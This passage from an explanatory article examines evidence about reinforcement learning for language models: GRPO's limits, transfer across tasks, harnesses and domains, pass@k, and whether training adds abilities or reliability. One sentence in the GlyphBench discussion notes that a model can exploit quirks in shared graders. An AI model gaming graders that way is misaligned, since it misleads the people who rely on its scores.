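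The gain was probably small because the remaining mistakes were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the fine-tuned model had not mastered, its three test attempts earned identical scores. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group of attempts, so it had little to learn from.

The experiment favored supervised training, because the program that generated the tasks also supplied perfect examples. The reinforcement learning was also very short, with 60 steps of 16 tasks and eight attempts per task. That makes 7,680 rollouts, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The entire study cost $8.69 in computing, so repeating it with more seeds and longer training would be cheap.

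Kirouane and Petrocheilos's result suggests that reinforcement learning can add more when a fine-tuned model's answers to the same question earn different scores. Their fine-tuned model used the wrong format in about a quarter of its answers. If it sometimes used the right format and sometimes the wrong one on the same question, then GRPO had the score differences it needs within each group of answers. A developer can check for these differences before starting reinforcement learning by sampling several answers per task from the fine-tuned model and counting the tasks on which the scores differ.

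### New tasks and other harnesses

A model should at least improve on new tasks of the kind it practiced. In the GlyphBench experiment with text-based games, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one model on 100 games and tested it on new instances of the same games. Its average return rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. Simple memorization of the training instances can't explain this gain, but the new instances share the same rules, actions and graders, so a model can still exploit quirks in any of these.

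A test on someone else's tasks is more informative than a test on new tasks from the generator used in training. In *Endless Terminals*, for example, the model with the largest gain on new tasks from its own generator hardly improved on tasks written by people. Jiaxin Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, considers this gap one of the places where research on training environments is most likely to claim too much.

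The data supplier Surge AI reports a more encouraging case. It trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters on office-style tasks that usually take at least 25 to 40 rounds of tool calls. The gains shrank on tests that Surge had not built:

| Test | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| New tasks from Surge's own collection | 17.3 |
| Toolathlon, tasks that combine many tools | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 5.3 |
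| BFCL-V4, correct use of functions | 3.5 |

Surge did not train on any of the three outside benchmarks. But its collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", so Toolathlon, the outside benchmark with the largest gain, is probably the one most similar to the training tasks. The figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they come from a company that sells the environment.

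Whether a gain carries over to another harness needs a separate test, because the harness alone can affect scores considerably. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol play the survival game Craftax in two harnesses. At the highest reasoning effort, it earned about 11% of the maximum reward when the harness supplied only the instructions and history, and 15.8% when the harness also maintained a short memory of plans and gave guidance. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did better in the simple harness at the effort level tested. Each average covers only five games, but a harness that helps one model may not help another.

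These models had no extra training on the game, so the results don't show whether a trained skill carries over to a different harness. Finding out requires testing the model before and after training, both in the harness used for training and in another one. Suppose the score rises from 20% to 30% in the training harness and from 25% to 28% in the other. The gain is 10 points in the first and 3 in the second, so most of the improvement did not carry over. Someone who compared only the scores after training, 30% and 28%, would miss this.

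This comparison is especially relevant to commercial coding agents. Hugging Face reports that companies train models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to use the companies' own harnesses, so a customer who uses a different harness may benefit less from that training.

### Other domains and real work

Evidence on transfer between domains is mixed. Besides training on games, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 100 mathematics problems and, separately, on 100 programming problems. They then tested each version on 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym:

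| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. This interval, too, accounts only for variation in the choice of problems, not between training runs, so another run could reverse the order. The gain of more than six points over the untrained model is harder to attribute to chance. Results were inconclusive on SWE-bench and on MathArena, a collection of recent mathematics competitions.

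Two claims from industry seem to conflict. Alibaba's Qwen team says in *Qwen3.5* (Alibaba Cloud, February 2026) that its post-training gains over the Qwen3 models came mainly from scaling up reinforcement-learning tasks and environments of nearly every kind. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

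The Qwen team's benchmark results fit its claim but don't establish it. On the five agent benchmarks the team used to illustrate the effect, Qwen3.5 averages 48.3, compared with 37.9 for the earlier Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3.5 averages lower, at 89.9 compared with 92.5. The models also differ in size, design and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the environments. The team measured the effect of scaling by the model's average rank among its competitors, which doesn't show the size of an improvement, because a model that leads by 0.1 points has the same rank as one that leads by 20.

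The founder's opinion has even less evidence behind it, since Barber and Denain report no measurements for it. In the experiment by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, mathematics transferred better than programming, although Reasoning Gym includes algebra and other mathematical puzzles. Mathematics may well help less with tasks such as updating customer records, but this experiment didn't test that.

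The two claims are compatible, because adding many kinds of environment could help even if mathematics alone transfers poorly. Controlled experiments such as *Agent World Model* are stronger evidence for the benefits of variety than either statement from industry. But according to Jiaxin Zhang, the average score in another project, Agent-World, roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then leveled off.

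A benchmark gain is only indirect evidence that a model will do better at real work. One researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass a coding task's tests, but some make better engineering choices than others. A model could therefore pass more tests without saving its users much time. To measure the benefit directly, a company could assign real jobs at random to the old and new models, without telling staff which model did each one, and record how much of the work they accept and how long they spend correcting it. Before training, Surge's model often collected the right information for an office task but never wrote the required file. Learning to finish the job would be useful in many offices, but the tests used prepared tasks with automatic graders rather than requests from actual employees, so they measured that benefit only indirectly.

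### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish the two, they often use *pass@k*, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy.

To estimate pass@k for a problem, a researcher makes n attempts, counts the c successes and calculates

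pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 16 attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 0.45.

Suppose a model initially solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never:

| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
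| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 64 | Nearly 100% | 60% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer. But the original model could solve every problem given enough attempts, so training made it more reliable on six problems and narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Shao and colleagues, citing several earlier papers, propose that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. When random rewards work, they strongly support this view, because they contain no information about which answers are right. Verma agrees in a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The way GRPO calculates its updates also supports this view, since a problem that the model never solves provides no successful attempt to reinforce.

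The argument is incomplete, because practice on easier tasks can make a harder one possible. On a 40-step task, raising the model's chance of success per step from 0.8 to 0.95 raises its overall success rate from about 0.01% to 13%. Before the improvement, the model could usually do each step but almost never finished the whole task. Users would notice the difference, though whether it counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

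Shao and colleagues also limited their proposal to the amount of compute common in open research in 2025. It may not hold for companies that train models for much longer.

Results from 2026 show why one score is not enough, though they don't settle the dispute. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%, so initial accuracy alone didn't predict how much each could improve. At a middle stage of pretraining, correct rewards helped while random ones did little, so the model still needed information about which answers were right. It may have been learning something new, or it may have needed guidance to combine skills it already had.

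*The Illusion of Diversity* shows that the choice of algorithm affects both average accuracy and pass@32. VEPO scored 1.9 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO on average accuracy and 1.2 to 1.6 points higher on pass@32. This compares two training methods, so it doesn't show whether either one solves problems that the starting model couldn't.

The success rate of Surge's model on the office category of Toolathlon rose from 0.0% to 16.5%, but this may not mean that reinforcement learning gave it a new ability. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts would also usually score zero on a small set of tasks, and the supervised examples may have taught the model the missing skill before reinforcement learning began. Results in this category also depend heavily on k, the number of attempts per task. Surge's model beat GPT-5.5 with one attempt but was far behind with four.

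A high pass@k can also result from guessing. Eight random guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 90% of the time. A fair test of new abilities needs answers that are hard to guess, a large k, and a starting model with a good prompt. On present evidence, greater reliability explains many of the gains from short training runs, but the claim that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities remains unproven.

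### Questions to ask about a reported result

- How many times did the team train with each method, and does the margin of error cover repeated training or only the choice of test questions?
- Did the team choose the best run or checkpoint by its score on the same test?
- Did the starting model have an equally good prompt and the same harness?
- How much of the gain appears with random rewards, or with supervised training on the same tasks?
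- Does the gain hold for another model family, and on problems newer than the model's training data?
- Who built the test tasks, and how closely do they resemble the training tasks?
- If the test uses a different harness, how did the starting model score in it?
- How many attempts did each model have, and how many will a user have?
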